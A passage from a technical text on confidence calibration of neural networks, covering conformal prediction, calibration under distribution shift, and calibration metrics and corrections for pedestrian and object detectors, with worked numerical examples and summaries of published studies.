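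The guarantee requires the ten calibration cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the eleven is equally likely. Then, barring ties, the new image's true-class score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to eleventh. The set contains the true label whenever that rank is among the first nine, so the probability of coverage is 9/11, or about 82%. This probability does not depend on the quality of the network, but a poor network needs larger sets to reach it.

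Ten cases are too few for a very high target such as 95%. The position would be 11 × 0.95 = 10.45, rounded up to 11, but there are only ten scores. The only safe set would then contain every class.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 82% is an average over both new images and possible calibration sets. An engineer has only one calibration set, and about one in seven sets of ten cases would give her long-run coverage below 70%. With 1,000 cases and a target of 90%, coverage would usually be within two percentage points of the target.

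The guarantee also does not apply to a particular patient or road. Suppose a clinic's sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of 900 patients with common conditions and for 45% of 100 patients with rare ones. Overall coverage is 90%, which meets the guarantee, but the sets miss more than half of the rare diagnoses. The clinic could fit a separate threshold for each group it can identify in advance, but this would require more labelled data. The guarantee does not apply separately to sets with a single label either, so a program should not treat such a label as 90% certain.

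Exchangeability fails when the new cases come from a different source than the calibration cases, so a threshold fitted on summer data has no guarantee in snow. Wrong labels in the calibration set also distort the threshold. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, developed corrections for such label errors, which are common in medical imaging because experts often disagree. Penso considers prediction sets well suited to medical imaging because a doctor makes the final decision and has fewer diagnoses to consider, though only clinical studies can show whether the sets help.

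### Temperature and the size of the sets

Without the conformal step, raising the temperature can enlarge the prediction set. Suppose an engineer adds classes to the set, most likely first, until their probabilities total at least 90%. At a temperature of 1, logits of (5, 2, 0) give the top class a probability of 0.95, so the set has one label. At a temperature of 2, the top class gets 0.77, so the set has two. An overconfident network therefore produces sets that are too small.

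Conformal prediction recomputes the threshold after the scaling, which cancels some or all of this effect. With two classes and the simple score, temperature doesn't change the sets, because it leaves all the scores in the same order. With more classes, it can change that order and therefore the sets. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) studies this interaction.

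Many conformal methods instead use an adaptive score, which adds up the probabilities from the most likely class down to the true one. At a very high temperature, all classes have nearly equal probabilities, so this score depends almost entirely on the true class's rank. Every image's prediction set then has the same number of labels, to within one, so its size no longer distinguishes a clear image from a doubtful one.

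The coverage guarantee holds at any temperature, provided the engineer chooses the temperature and sets the threshold on different data. A temperature that gives good calibration may not give the smallest prediction sets, so she should compare average set size, and coverage within important groups, on further labelled cases.

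## Calibration when the data change

Correcting a network's confidence requires labelled cases that resemble those it will later be used on. Accuracy at a given confidence is an average over all inputs with that confidence, so it changes with the mix of inputs. For example, a model that gives 1,000 patients a 0.7 probability of disease is calibrated for them if half have a true probability of 0.9 and half 0.5. If four fifths of the patients with that score at another hospital are in the higher-risk group, 82% of the patients with that score have the disease. The model is then underconfident there, although neither the model nor the risk within each group has changed.

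Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, show a more extreme case. They trained a small network on artificial two-class data, corrected its probabilities with isotonic regression, and then shifted the inputs. Among cases with a corrected probability between 0.7 and 0.8, 70% to 80% of the original ones were positive, compared with nearly all of the new ones. On the new data, the corrected network was worse calibrated than the uncorrected one.

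### What can change

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each class for a given input does not. Moving a network to a hospital with older patients is an example, if age is among the inputs. A network that output the true probability for every input would stay calibrated under any such shift. Real networks don't, so their errors can average out differently on the new inputs.

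Under *label shift*, the classes become more or less common, but each class looks the same as before. For example, fewer of the people tested for flu outside flu season have it, but those who do have the usual symptoms.

Under *concept shift*, the relation between inputs and classes changes. For example, if attackers adopt a remote-control program that previously only administrators ran, the same file goes from probably harmless to probably malicious.

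The new data may also contain classes the network has never seen. Every answer it gives on these classes is wrong, so the lowest possible confidence is best. Real changes often combine several of these types. For example, a new hospital may have a different scanner, different patients and a different rate of disease.

### When an attack becomes ten times rarer

Label shift is the easiest change to correct, because Bayes' rule gives the new probability exactly. For a calibrated two-class model that outputs a probability $p$ of the positive class, it is

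$$p' = \frac{w_1\, p}{w_1\, p + w_0\,(1-p)}, \qquad w_y = \frac{\text{new frequency of class } y}{\text{old frequency of class } y}$$

*Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (2026) uses the same weights and points out that they exist only if every class in the new data also occurred in the old data.

Suppose 1% of files used to be malware and now only 0.1% are. Out of a million files, the detector used to give a score of 0.5 to 200 of the 10,000 malicious files and to 200 harmless ones, so the score was correct. Out of a million files now, it gives that score to 20 malicious files and about 202 harmless ones, so the true probability is 20/222, or about 0.09. The true probability is now 0.47 for a score of 0.9 and 0.91 for a score of 0.99. A program that isolates a computer when a file scores 0.9 or higher would therefore act on some files that are more likely harmless than malicious.

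The detector still ranks the files as well as before, and subtracting 2.3 from each file's log-odds restores calibration. Platt scaling can make this correction, but temperature scaling cannot.

The correction requires the new frequency, which can sometimes be estimated from unlabelled data. If the detector still flags 90% of malware and 1% of harmless files, and now flags 1.09% of all files, then about 0.1% of all files must be malware. Given the class weights, *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) estimates the calibration error in the new setting by reweighting the old labelled cases.

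These methods all fail if the examples within each class change. Suppose an update to harmless software raises the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.1%. The detector then flags 1.19% of files, and the same calculation gives a malware rate of 0.21%, about twice the true rate.

### The 2019 benchmark

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of confidence estimates when the data change. They trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, news articles, 37 million online advertisements and a genomics problem, and tested them on increasingly altered data. They damaged the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of severity. In the advertising data, they replaced a growing share of the category values with random ones.

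Every method became less accurate and gave worse probabilities as the shift grew. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on unaltered and slightly altered images, but its ECE rose sharply as the damage increased. On badly damaged images, deep ensembles did best, followed by Monte Carlo dropout, temperature scaling and the uncorrected network. Bayesian methods applied only to the last layer did worse than no correction.

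Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no improvement under medium or heavy shift, so an ensemble's advantage did not come from its size alone. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of an ensemble of fifty. The ranking of methods depended on the dataset. Variational inference, a Bayesian method, did best on the digits but was hard to train on larger problems. On the advertisements, dropout overtook ensembles on the Brier score once more than 60% of the category values were random, and temperature scaling did worse than no correction.

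The study showed that good calibration on familiar data is weak evidence of good calibration on altered data. It used artificially damaged data, and its image networks were ResNets with 20 and 50 layers. Its ranking is less secure today because Hekler and colleagues found in 2025 that some newer models start out underconfident, so correcting their confidence can do harm under severe shift.

### Natural shifts

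Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, repeated the comparison on shifts that occur in practice:

| Task | Classes | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Living things (Living17) | 17 | Subtypes within each class |
| Broad categories (Entity30) | 30 | Subtypes within each class |
| Wildlife photographs | 182 | Camera location, class frequencies |
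| Objects (DomainNet) | 345 | Photographs become sketches, paintings and clip art |
| Tumours in tissue slides | 2 | Hospital and staining |
| Disease in chest X-rays | 2 | Scanner, patients, disease frequency |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | Equipment, country, disease frequency |
| Breast density | 4 | Mammography scanner |

They trained 420 models, 240 from random weights and 180 by fine-tuning foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data). They used five training losses: cross-entropy, label smoothing, an entropy penalty, label smoothing with an entropy penalty, and focal loss. They then compared ten post-hoc methods, including temperature scaling, versions of isotonic regression, and methods designed for shift.

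Adding a little unrelated data to the calibration set was the most effective change for a single model. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures and gave each one equal target probabilities for all classes. About one texture for every ten ordinary images worked well. Adding the textures improved calibration on the shifted data in all eight tasks, even for mammograms and tissue slides, which look nothing like the textures. Temperature scaling with the textures did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shift.

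With temperature scaling, the textures can affect confidence only by changing the single temperature. For the 100 calibration images with logits (4, 2, 0), the best temperature was 1.98. Adding ten unrelated images with the same logits and equal target probabilities raises it to 2.24, which lowers confidence from 0.67 to 0.63 on all images with those logits, familiar or not. This helps if the shift makes the network overconfident, but a network that was calibrated on familiar data becomes underconfident on that data. Roschewitz and colleagues found that on five of the eight tasks, methods that improved calibration under shift tended to worsen it on unshifted data. An engineer who expects little change should therefore leave the textures out.

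The choice of training loss made no consistent difference when a post-hoc correction was applied after training. Without that correction, label smoothing combined with an entropy penalty gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and neither was as reliable alone.

Fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated than models trained from random weights, on both shifted and unshifted data, whichever correction was applied afterwards. Their size does not explain this, because among models trained from random weights, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated, and a Vision Transformer was better calibrated when pretrained than when trained from scratch. Fine-tuned models still became better calibrated with a correction that included the textures.

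Roschewitz and colleagues also built ensembles of three models. Ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members, and fitting a temperature to each member before averaging gave a lower ECE on shifted data than fitting one afterwards. On unshifted data, fitting one afterwards was usually better, as in Rahaman and Thiery's experiments. Averaging introduces underconfidence, which probably offsets some of the networks' overconfidence under shift. Adding textures as well often lowered confidence too far and made ensembles worse, so the best method overall was to fine-tune several foundation models, fit an ordinary temperature to each, and average their predictions.

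### Weighting the old data

Several methods try to adapt the correction to the particular change. Importance weighting is for covariate shift, when an engineer has labelled old data and unlabelled new inputs. She fits the temperature on the old data but gives more weight to the cases that are common in the new setting. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the old and new densities of an input, then

$$\text{average loss on new data} = \text{average of } \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \times \text{loss on old data}$$

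*Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Park, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) estimates the ratio by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If this classifier gives an image a probability $g$ of being old, the image's weight is $(1-g)/g$, so an image with $g = 0.2$ counts four times.

The method works only if the relation between inputs and labels stays the same and every kind of new input occurs in the old data. If the new data include snow scenes and the calibration set has none, no weighting can correct for that. If the set has only a few, they get very large weights, which makes the weighted average noisy. Suppose 990 of 1,000 calibration images have a weight of 0.1 and the other ten have a weight of 90. The weighted average is then about as noisy as one from 12 equally weighted images. Errors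 in the second classifier also matter more when weights are large. Park and colleagues' bound on the calibration error multiplies them by $(1+U)^4$, where $U$ is the largest possible weight. For $U = 10$, this factor is 14,641.

Park and colleagues, like Pampari and Ermon, reduce the weights by computing them on learned features in which old and new inputs look alike. This can fail if the features also drop information that affects the label.

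### A temperature for each input

Density-aware calibration needs no data from the new setting. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, give each input its own temperature, which rises with its distance from the training data:

$$T(x) = w_0 + \sum_{l} w_l\, s_l(x), \qquad w_l \ge 0$$

Here $s_l(x)$ is the distance in layer $l$ from the input $x$ to its $k$-th nearest training example, with $k$ between 10 and 200. The engineer fits the weights on the ordinary calibration set and can then apply a standard correction to the result.

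Adding this method to temperature scaling lowered the average ECE of a VGG16 network from 11.5% to 6.5% on damaged and undamaged CIFAR-100 images. For a ResNet, the average fell only from 11.4% to 10.7%. A Vision Transformer on ImageNet had an ECE of 3.8% without correction. Temperature scaling raised it to 4.2%, and adding the method brought it back to 3.8%.

The method works only if error increases with distance from the training data. A new scanner may change the colours of every image without making any of them harder to classify, and the method would then lower confidence unnecessarily. Under concept shift, the correct label for a familiar file can change, and the file's distance from the training data does not reveal the change. On natural shifts, Roschewitz and colleagues found large gains for mammograms, harm in some combinations for tissue slides, and little effect on many tasks.

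Energy-based calibration, from Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, uses only the logits. The energy of an input is

$$F = -\log\left(e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

An input's energy retains information that softmax discards. The logits (4, 2, 0) and (10, 8, 6) give the same probabilities, but their energies are −4.1 and −10.1. Kim and Kwon fit one bell curve to the energies of correct answers and another to those of wrong answers and unrelated images. An input's temperature falls if its energy is typical of correct answers and rises if it is typical of wrong ones.

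The method therefore depends on energy also separating right answers from wrong ones in the new setting. If a shift produces wrong answers with large logits, the method can raise their confidence further. Kim and Kwon reported strong results on artificially damaged images, but their method used extra, unrelated images that the competing methods did not use. When Roschewitz and colleagues gave the competing methods the same images, they found no significant difference, so the extra data probably explains most of the advantage.

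### Calibrating on unlabelled new data

Another approach is to estimate the network's accuracy on the new data and adjust its confidence to match. Penso found that existing methods often fail when the new data differ greatly from the old. Penso's method estimates accuracy on the new data from accuracy on the old data and the measured difference between the two sets.

The accuracy estimate limits how well such a correction can work. If an engineer sets average confidence to 70% and true accuracy is 60%, the ECE is at least 10 percentage points, whatever form the correction takes. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) states that its label-free method also depends on the accuracy estimate.

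Estimating accuracy without labels is still hard. When the data change, a network's confidence may no longer track its accuracy, and several networks may give the same wrong answer. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, therefore also use a foundation model. They rescale its probabilities to match the original network's, blend the two, and measure how closely the network's predictions match the blend. Across 18 test datasets, the estimated error rate was off by 6.5 percentage points on average, compared with 6.7 for the next best method. The approach fails where the foundation model makes the same mistakes as the network.

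### Expectation consistency loss

Importance weighting is meant to make the old inputs as a whole resemble the new ones. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) proved in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that a weaker condition is enough to preserve calibration under covariate shift. Calibration carries over if and only if, for each score, the old and new inputs that receive it have the same average true probability.

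Their example has one input, $x$, centred on −0.5 in the old data and 0.5 in the new. The model's score is $1 - 0.25x^2$ and the true probability is $1 - 0.5|x|$. The model gives a score of 0.75 only at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, where the true probability is 0.5. The shift makes $x = 1$ more common, but the model remains exactly as overconfident as before.

The method turns this condition into a training loss. It sorts old and new inputs into bins by score and penalizes any difference in average true probability between the old and new inputs in the same bin. The true probabilities are unknown, so a second output layer, trained on the old labels, estimates them. This estimate is the weak point, because the second layer can also be wrong on new inputs, and the loss may then pull the scores towards wrong values. Dong and colleagues also exclude label shift and assume a fixed relation between inputs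 and labels.

They tested the method on three collections of digits, training on two and testing on the third. The table gives the ECE in percent for LeNet. TransCal uses importance weighting, and PseudoCal blends images to make a substitute for the new data.

| Method | MNIST | USPS | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27.3 | 22.9 | 61.9 |
| Temperature scaling | 27.7 | 22.7 | 61.3 |
| TransCal | 26.9 | 21.8 | 63.7 |
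| PseudoCal | 9.1 | 8.9 | 52.4 |
| Expectation consistency loss | 8.5 | 8.1 | 21.5 |
| Calibration with labels from the new data | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The new loss had the lowest ECE of the label-free methods, but its 21.5-point error is still far too large for a threshold based on costs. Using labels from the new collection almost eliminated the error. LeNet is a very small network, but the gap was also wide for the two larger networks in the same experiment.

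### Whether a guarantee is possible without labels

No method can guarantee calibration from unlabelled new data alone. Suppose a network gives 1,000 new images a confidence of 0.8. The images would look the same whether its answers were all correct or all wrong, so any correction made without labels would output the same confidence in both cases and be miscalibrated in at least one.

Doula (2026), in *Conformal Calibration Transfer*, proved that prediction sets must be large if they are to contain the true label 90% of the time whatever the new labels are. The sets must meet that target even if every image belongs to class 1, or every image belongs to class 2, and so on. Each class must therefore appear in at least 90% of the sets, so with ten classes the average set contains at least nine. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026)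 reaches a similar conclusion for coverage of each class separately when inputs and labels change together.

A guarantee must therefore rest on an assumption about the change. Doula considers a camera upgrade, where the engineer has labelled images from the old camera and unlabelled pairs of images showing the same scene through both cameras. She trains a network to translate old images into new ones, keeps their labels, and calibrates on the translations. She then compares the classifier's uncertainty on translated and real new images. Suppose 80% of the translations but only 76% of the real images fall below some level of uncertainty. The gap is 4 points, so she aims for 94% coverage on the translations to get 90% on the real images.

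The guarantee assumes that this gap in uncertainty is at least about as large as the gap in the conformal scores, which can be checked only with labels. The method also needs a lot of data. At 95% certainty, the allowance for sampling noise is 9.4 percentage points with 1,000 images of each kind, nearly the whole 10% error budget, and falls to 0.9 points with 100,000 of each.

### Monitoring in use

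A monitor without labels can detect a change in the inputs, average confidence or share of alarms, but it cannot determine whether the change affects calibration. Dong and colleagues give an example of a large shift that leaves calibration unchanged, while a pure concept shift can ruin calibration without changing the inputs or scores. The cause of a change may also be unclear, since a rise in malware alarms can mean more malware or more false alarms.

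A small random sample of new labels is often more informative. If a network is right 80% of the time, 100 labels estimate its accuracy with an average error of about 3 percentage points, about half the error of Li and colleagues' label-free method. They can also show whether the network is generally overconfident or underconfident, but they are too few for a detailed reliability diagram. But labels may arrive late, since a biopsy result can take days and a patient's outcome can take years.

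Random samples work badly for rare events. If 0.1% of files are malware, 1,000 random labels will include one malicious file on average. The operator can instead label a larger share of the high-scoring files and weight each labelled file by one divided by its chance of selection. She still has to label some low-scoring files, because malware given a very low score never triggers an alarm.

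## Pedestrian and object detection

The classifiers described so far give one answer per image, whereas an object detector has to find an unknown number of objects and give each one a class, a position and a confidence score. This complicates calibration, because a detection can have the right class in the wrong place, and a pedestrian the detector misses has no confidence score.

### From an image to a list of boxes

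A detector's network first outputs many candidate boxes, each with a position, width, height and a score for every class. Most of them cover background, and several usually cover the same object. A post-processing step discards the background boxes and the duplicates, then keeps either the boxes above a confidence threshold or a fixed number with the highest scores. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, the limit is usually 100 boxes per image.

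Detectors usually remove duplicate boxes with non-maximum suppression, which *Soft-NMS* (Bodla, Singh and colleagues, 2017) describes. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats with the boxes that remain. Detectors measure overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

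Non-maximum suppression can delete a correct box around a real person. Suppose two pedestrians each fill a box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and one stands 15 pixels to the side of the other. The boxes share 2,500 pixels and together cover 5,500, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.45. With an IoU limit of 0.4, the detector deletes the lower-scoring box, however high its score. Bodla and colleagues propose lowering that score instead of deleting the box.

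Zhou and Jia (2026), in *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors*, measured how many people a detector loses after its network has run. They left a trained detector unchanged and used a second model to rescore its candidate boxes, including discarded ones. On 319 crowd photographs with 7,246 labelled people, the detector's own output matched 5,684 people and the rescored output matched 6,004. The second model found 430 people whom the detector had missed and missed 110 whom the detector had found. Some missed pedestrians therefore have a scored candidate box that is discarded before it reaches the program that decides whether to brake.

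### What counts as a correct detection

A detection is correct if its class is right and its box overlaps a labelled object by at least a set amount, often an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.5. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues, 2020) defines calibration using precision instead of accuracy, so 90 of 100 detections with a confidence of 0.9 should be correct. It could not use recall, because a missed object has no confidence score.

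A calibrated detector can still be dangerous. If ten pedestrians are in view and the detector reports only one, with a confidence of 0.99, its calibration may be excellent even though it missed the other nine.

Measured calibration also depends on the required overlap. When Küppers and colleagues raised this overlap from 0.6 to 0.75, the calibration error of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, rose from 19% to 32%, although its boxes and scores had not changed. A detector's calibration error therefore means little unless the required overlap is reported with it.

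### Relaxed softmax

An early study of this problem in pedestrian detection was *Relaxed Softmax* by Neumann, Zisserman and Vedaldi (2018). Instead of fitting one temperature for all inputs, Neumann and colleagues had the network produce an extra output, $\alpha$, for each box and multiply that box's logits by it:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\alpha z_k}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha z_j}}$$

This makes $1/\alpha$ a temperature for each box. If the pedestrian logit is 3 and the background logit is 0, the confidence is 0.95 with $\alpha = 1$ and 0.82 with $\alpha = 0.5$. The network learns $\alpha$ together with its other outputs. The training loss is lower when $\alpha$ is small for the kinds of box the network often gets wrong and large for the kinds it usually gets right.

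Neumann and colleagues also changed the measure of calibration. The ordinary ECE weights each bin by its number of predictions, and nearly all of a detector's candidate boxes contain background and score close to zero. Their average calibration error gives every non-empty bin the same weight:

$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{M^+}\sum_{m} \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $M^+$ is the number of non-empty bins. Suppose 9,800 of 10,000 boxes have a confidence of 0.01 and are right 1% of the time. Another 100 have a confidence of 0.6 and are right 40% of the time, and the last 100 have a confidence of 0.9 and are right 60% of the time. The ECE is 0.5%, which looks superb. The average calibration error is 16.7%, which is a better description of the boxes that might make a car brake. Its disadvantage is that a bin with five boxes counts as much as one with 5,000, so it is noisier.

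Relaxed softmax can also change which pedestrians the detector finds. It changes the network and gives each box its own temperature, so it can reorder the boxes' scores. A post-hoc correction that keeps the order of the scores doesn't change the trade-off between missed pedestrians and false alarms.

A developer who tries relaxed softmax in a car should therefore compare the share of pedestrians missed as well as the calibration error. If the probabilities improved but the detector missed more people, the change would be hard to defend unless the rest of the system made good use of the better probabilities.

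### Position and size

A detector's confidence can be right on average but wrong for particular kinds of bounding box. Küppers and colleagues found that the uncorrected confidence scores of one detector, R-FCN, were more miscalibrated towards the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping off the kerb may first appear.

Their detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) can detect this. It sorts detections into bins by confidence and, if the tester wishes, by the box's position, width and height as well:

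$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_{n} \frac{|I(n)|}{|D|}\,\bigl|\text{prec}(n) - \text{conf}(n)\bigr|$$

Here $|I(n)|$ is the number of detections in bin $n$, $|D|$ is the total number, and $\text{prec}(n)$ and $\text{conf}(n)$ are the bin's precision and average confidence. Many later papers use the name D-ECE for the version that bins detections by confidence alone.

The corrections can use the same information. The simplest one extends Platt scaling by adding the box's centre $(c_x, c_y)$, width $w$ and height $h$ to the logit $z$:

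$$\hat{q} = \sigma(a_1 z + a_2 c_x + a_3 c_y + a_4 w + a_5 h + b)$$

More flexible versions also model how these quantities vary together.

Küppers and colleagues tested the corrections on COCO photographs. For the SSD detector, correcting the confidence alone lowered the calibration error from 6.6% to 1.3% when detections were grouped by confidence, but only from 11.4% to 10.7% when they were also grouped by box width and height. A correction that took width and height into account lowered the second error to 4.7%. Adding the box's position to the confidence correction improved the results slightly or not at all.

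With five bins for each of five quantities, D-ECE has 3,125 bins, and few test sets have enough detections to fill them. Küppers and colleagues ignored bins with fewer than eight detections, but noise still raises the measured error. Some of the 4% to 5% error that remained after their best corrections may therefore be due to chance. For the same reason, D-ECE values computed with different numbers of bins are not comparable.

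### How well the box fits

D-ECE treats a box that barely passes the overlap test the same as a perfect one. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, wanted confidence to reflect the fit of the box too. For each class, their localization-aware error (LaECE) compares average confidence with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes:

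$$\text{LaECE}_c = \sum_{j} \frac{|D_j|}{|D|}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(j) - \text{prec}(j) \times \text{IoU}(j)\bigr|$$

The final figure is the average over classes. If ten boxes each have a confidence of 0.8, and eight of them are correct with an average IoU of 0.75, the target is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The D-ECE is then zero and the LaECE is 0.2.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the use. A braking rule that weighs the consequences of braking and not braking needs the probability that a person is there, and an imprecise box should not lower that probability when the person's presence is certain. A program that tracks the person's path does need a measure of the box's precision, but a separate estimate of the position error would serve it better than a score that combines precision with the probability that a person is there.

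Oksuz and colleagues also showed that a detector can easily be made to look calibrated. They added dummy boxes one pixel in size with a confidence of zero. These boxes never match an object, so their confidence is exactly right, and the measured calibration error fell as they added more. Average precision, the usual measure of a detector's accuracy, did not change. Real detectors also return many more boxes than there are objects. The detector ATSS returned 86 boxes per COCO image, while the average image contains 7.3 labelled objects.

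To fix this, they choose a confidence threshold before measuring anything, picking the one with the lowest localization-recall-precision error. This error adds up false alarms, missed objects and the poor fit of correct boxes, then divides by the total number of false alarms, missed objects and correct boxes. It therefore accounts for missed objects, which calibration measures leave out. The best thresholds were about 0.3 for ATSS and 0.7 for Faster R-CNN, and both detectors then returned about six boxes per image.

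A detector can also reject a whole image. Oksuz and colleagues averaged the uncertainty of an image's three most confident boxes to separate street scenes from images containing none of the classes the detector knew. A randomly chosen unfamiliar image had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen street scene about 97% of the time. But the street scenes in the test all contained known objects. An empty road has no confident boxes either, so the method might well reject it as unfamiliar.

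### Training losses against post-hoc corrections

Much of the research after 2020 tried to calibrate detectors during training. *Bridging Precision and Confidence* (Munir, Khan and colleagues, 2023) adds a loss term that aligns the confidence of boxes with their precision. Cal-DETR, another training method, estimates uncertainty from disagreement between the layers of a transformer detector. Papers of this kind usually reported that their method beat temperature scaling.

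In 2024, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, found that the comparisons had been unfair in several ways:

- The papers measured calibration only on boxes with a confidence above 0.30. Cal-DETR beat temperature scaling at that threshold and lost to it at the others that Kuzucu and colleagues tried.
- They fitted the post-hoc correction on a different collection of photographs from the one they tested on. Isotonic regression fitted this way had a D-ECE of 14.2% on COCO, worse than no correction. Fitted on COCO images, it had 1.3%.
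- On Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes, they trained the ordinary detector too briefly and on images that were too small. With four times as much training and larger images, its D-ECE fell from 13.8% to 2.9%, and Cal-DETR trained in the same way reached 4.0%.

The table shows the results of the fairer comparison, in percent, all with the same transformer detector. Every column except the first uses a stricter form of LaECE, in which confidence should equal the average IoU and a false alarm counts as an IoU of zero.

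| Method | COCO, D-ECE | COCO | COCO, damaged images | New photographs | Cityscapes with fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.8 | 12.7 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 18.5 |
| Munir and colleagues' loss | 9.8 | 12.4 | 14.1 | 17.3 | 24.7 |
| Cal-DETR | 8.7 | 11.6 | 13.8 | 18.8 | 20.0 |
| Platt scaling | 0.9 | 9.6 | 12.8 | 17.0 | 11.3 |
| Isotonic regression | 1.3 | 7.7 | 10.7 | 17.2 | 10.0 |

On COCO, isotonic regression had a detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) 7.4 points lower than Cal-DETR's, and Platt scaling's was slightly lower than that. Both methods took far less computation than retraining a detector. They also calibrated well on foggy images, where the training losses made calibration worse than no correction. None of the methods in the table improved calibration on new photographs from another collection.

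Kuzucu and colleagues fitted each correction to the measure they would use to evaluate it, because fitting to one measure can worsen another. Platt scaling fitted for D-ECE raised the ordinary LaECE from 13.2% to 16.3%. A single score cannot be both the probability that an object is present and a rating of how well its box fits, so an engineer has to decide which one the rest of the car needs.

### Three dimensions and changed conditions

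A self-driving car needs to locate objects with three-dimensional boxes, using several cameras or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) calibrated one camera-based detector and one lidar-based detector on nuScenes, a collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. They counted a detection as correct if its centre was within a set distance of the real object's centre, because small errors sharply reduce the overlap between three-dimensional boxes.

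The method corrects each detection's confidence according to how closely the detection's internal features resemble those of correct detections in the training data. Density-aware calibration for images uses the same principle. The table gives the D-ECE in percent, averaged over confidence thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60. Both corrections use isotonic regression fitted to each class.

| Test | No correction | Isotonic regression | The same, density-aware |
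|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, ordinary data | 8.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Camera, damaged data | 13.0 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Lidar, ordinary data | 15.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Lidar, damaged data | 22.5 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Camera, fitted in Boston and tested in Singapore | 10.1 | 5.1 | 3.6 |

Beemelmanns and colleagues write that, on damaged data, post-hoc corrections leave calibration error close to the uncorrected detector's. This applies to corrections fitted to all classes at once. When fitted to each class separately, isotonic regression still removed 43% of the camera detector's calibration error and 69% of the lidar detector's. Making the correction density-aware added little on damaged data but helped more between the two cities.

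Ensembles do well in image classification but did badly here. Combining six camera detectors left the D-ECE at 9.1% and lowered average precision from 38% to 33%. An ensemble has to match its members' boxes before averaging them, and in crowded scenes the matching merged neighbouring objects into one.

Each detection also came with an estimate of its position error. Such an estimate is calibrated if, for example, 90% of true positions fall inside the 90% interval. A separate correction for each class cut the average calibration gap for the box's centre from 4.4 to 1.7 percentage points with the cameras, and to 3.8 points on damaged data.

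### Tiny people and missing labels

The overlap rule works badly for distant people. If a box 32 pixels wide and 96 tall is off by two pixels sideways and one vertically, its IoU with the true box is 0.87. For a box of 4 by 12 pixels, the same error gives an IoU of 0.30, so the detection counts as a false alarm.

Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, trained a detector to find people in infrared drone images, where the median person fills a box of 12 by 19 pixels. Adding a training loss that pulled confidence towards an IoU-based target made calibration worse. In the images with the least contrast, calibration error rose from 0.069 to 0.076. The loss lowered the detector's confidence when it had found a person but drawn the box slightly off.

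The replacement for IoU depends mainly on the distance in pixels between the boxes being compared, and hardly on their size. It gives the two boxes in the example the same score, 0.87. Training with it improved calibration without lowering accuracy, and fitting isotonic regression afterwards improved calibration further. However, the new rule is lenient, and accepted 84% of detections with an IoU below 0.5. Their median distance from the person's centre was 4.5 pixels, more than a third of a typical person's width. That is close enough for a rescue team searching a hillside, but perhaps not for detecting whether someone is in a car's lane.

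Missing labels distort the measurement further. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had four standard image datasets relabelled, with at least 11 annotators judging each object. They then used expert checks to estimate that the original labels had left out 11% of visible objects in Cityscapes, 13% in COCO, 19% in Pascal VOC and 42% in KITTI, a dataset of German driving scenes. The KITTI figure includes distant regions that the dataset's makers deliberately left unlabelled. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the annotators largely agreed, the new labels added only 2% to 7%.

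Penquitt and colleagues found that the new labels changed detectors' accuracy scores but mostly not their ranking. Missing labels also affect measured calibration, which compares confidence with precision. Suppose 90 of 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.9 contain a pedestrian, but five of those pedestrians have no label. The measured precision is 85%, so a perfectly calibrated detector looks overconfident. A correction fitted to these labels would lower its confidence to 0.85. In a car, this error is dangerous because it understates the chance that a pedestrian is present. It is likely to be largest for small and half-hidden people, whom annotators most often overlook.

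### The crash in Tempe

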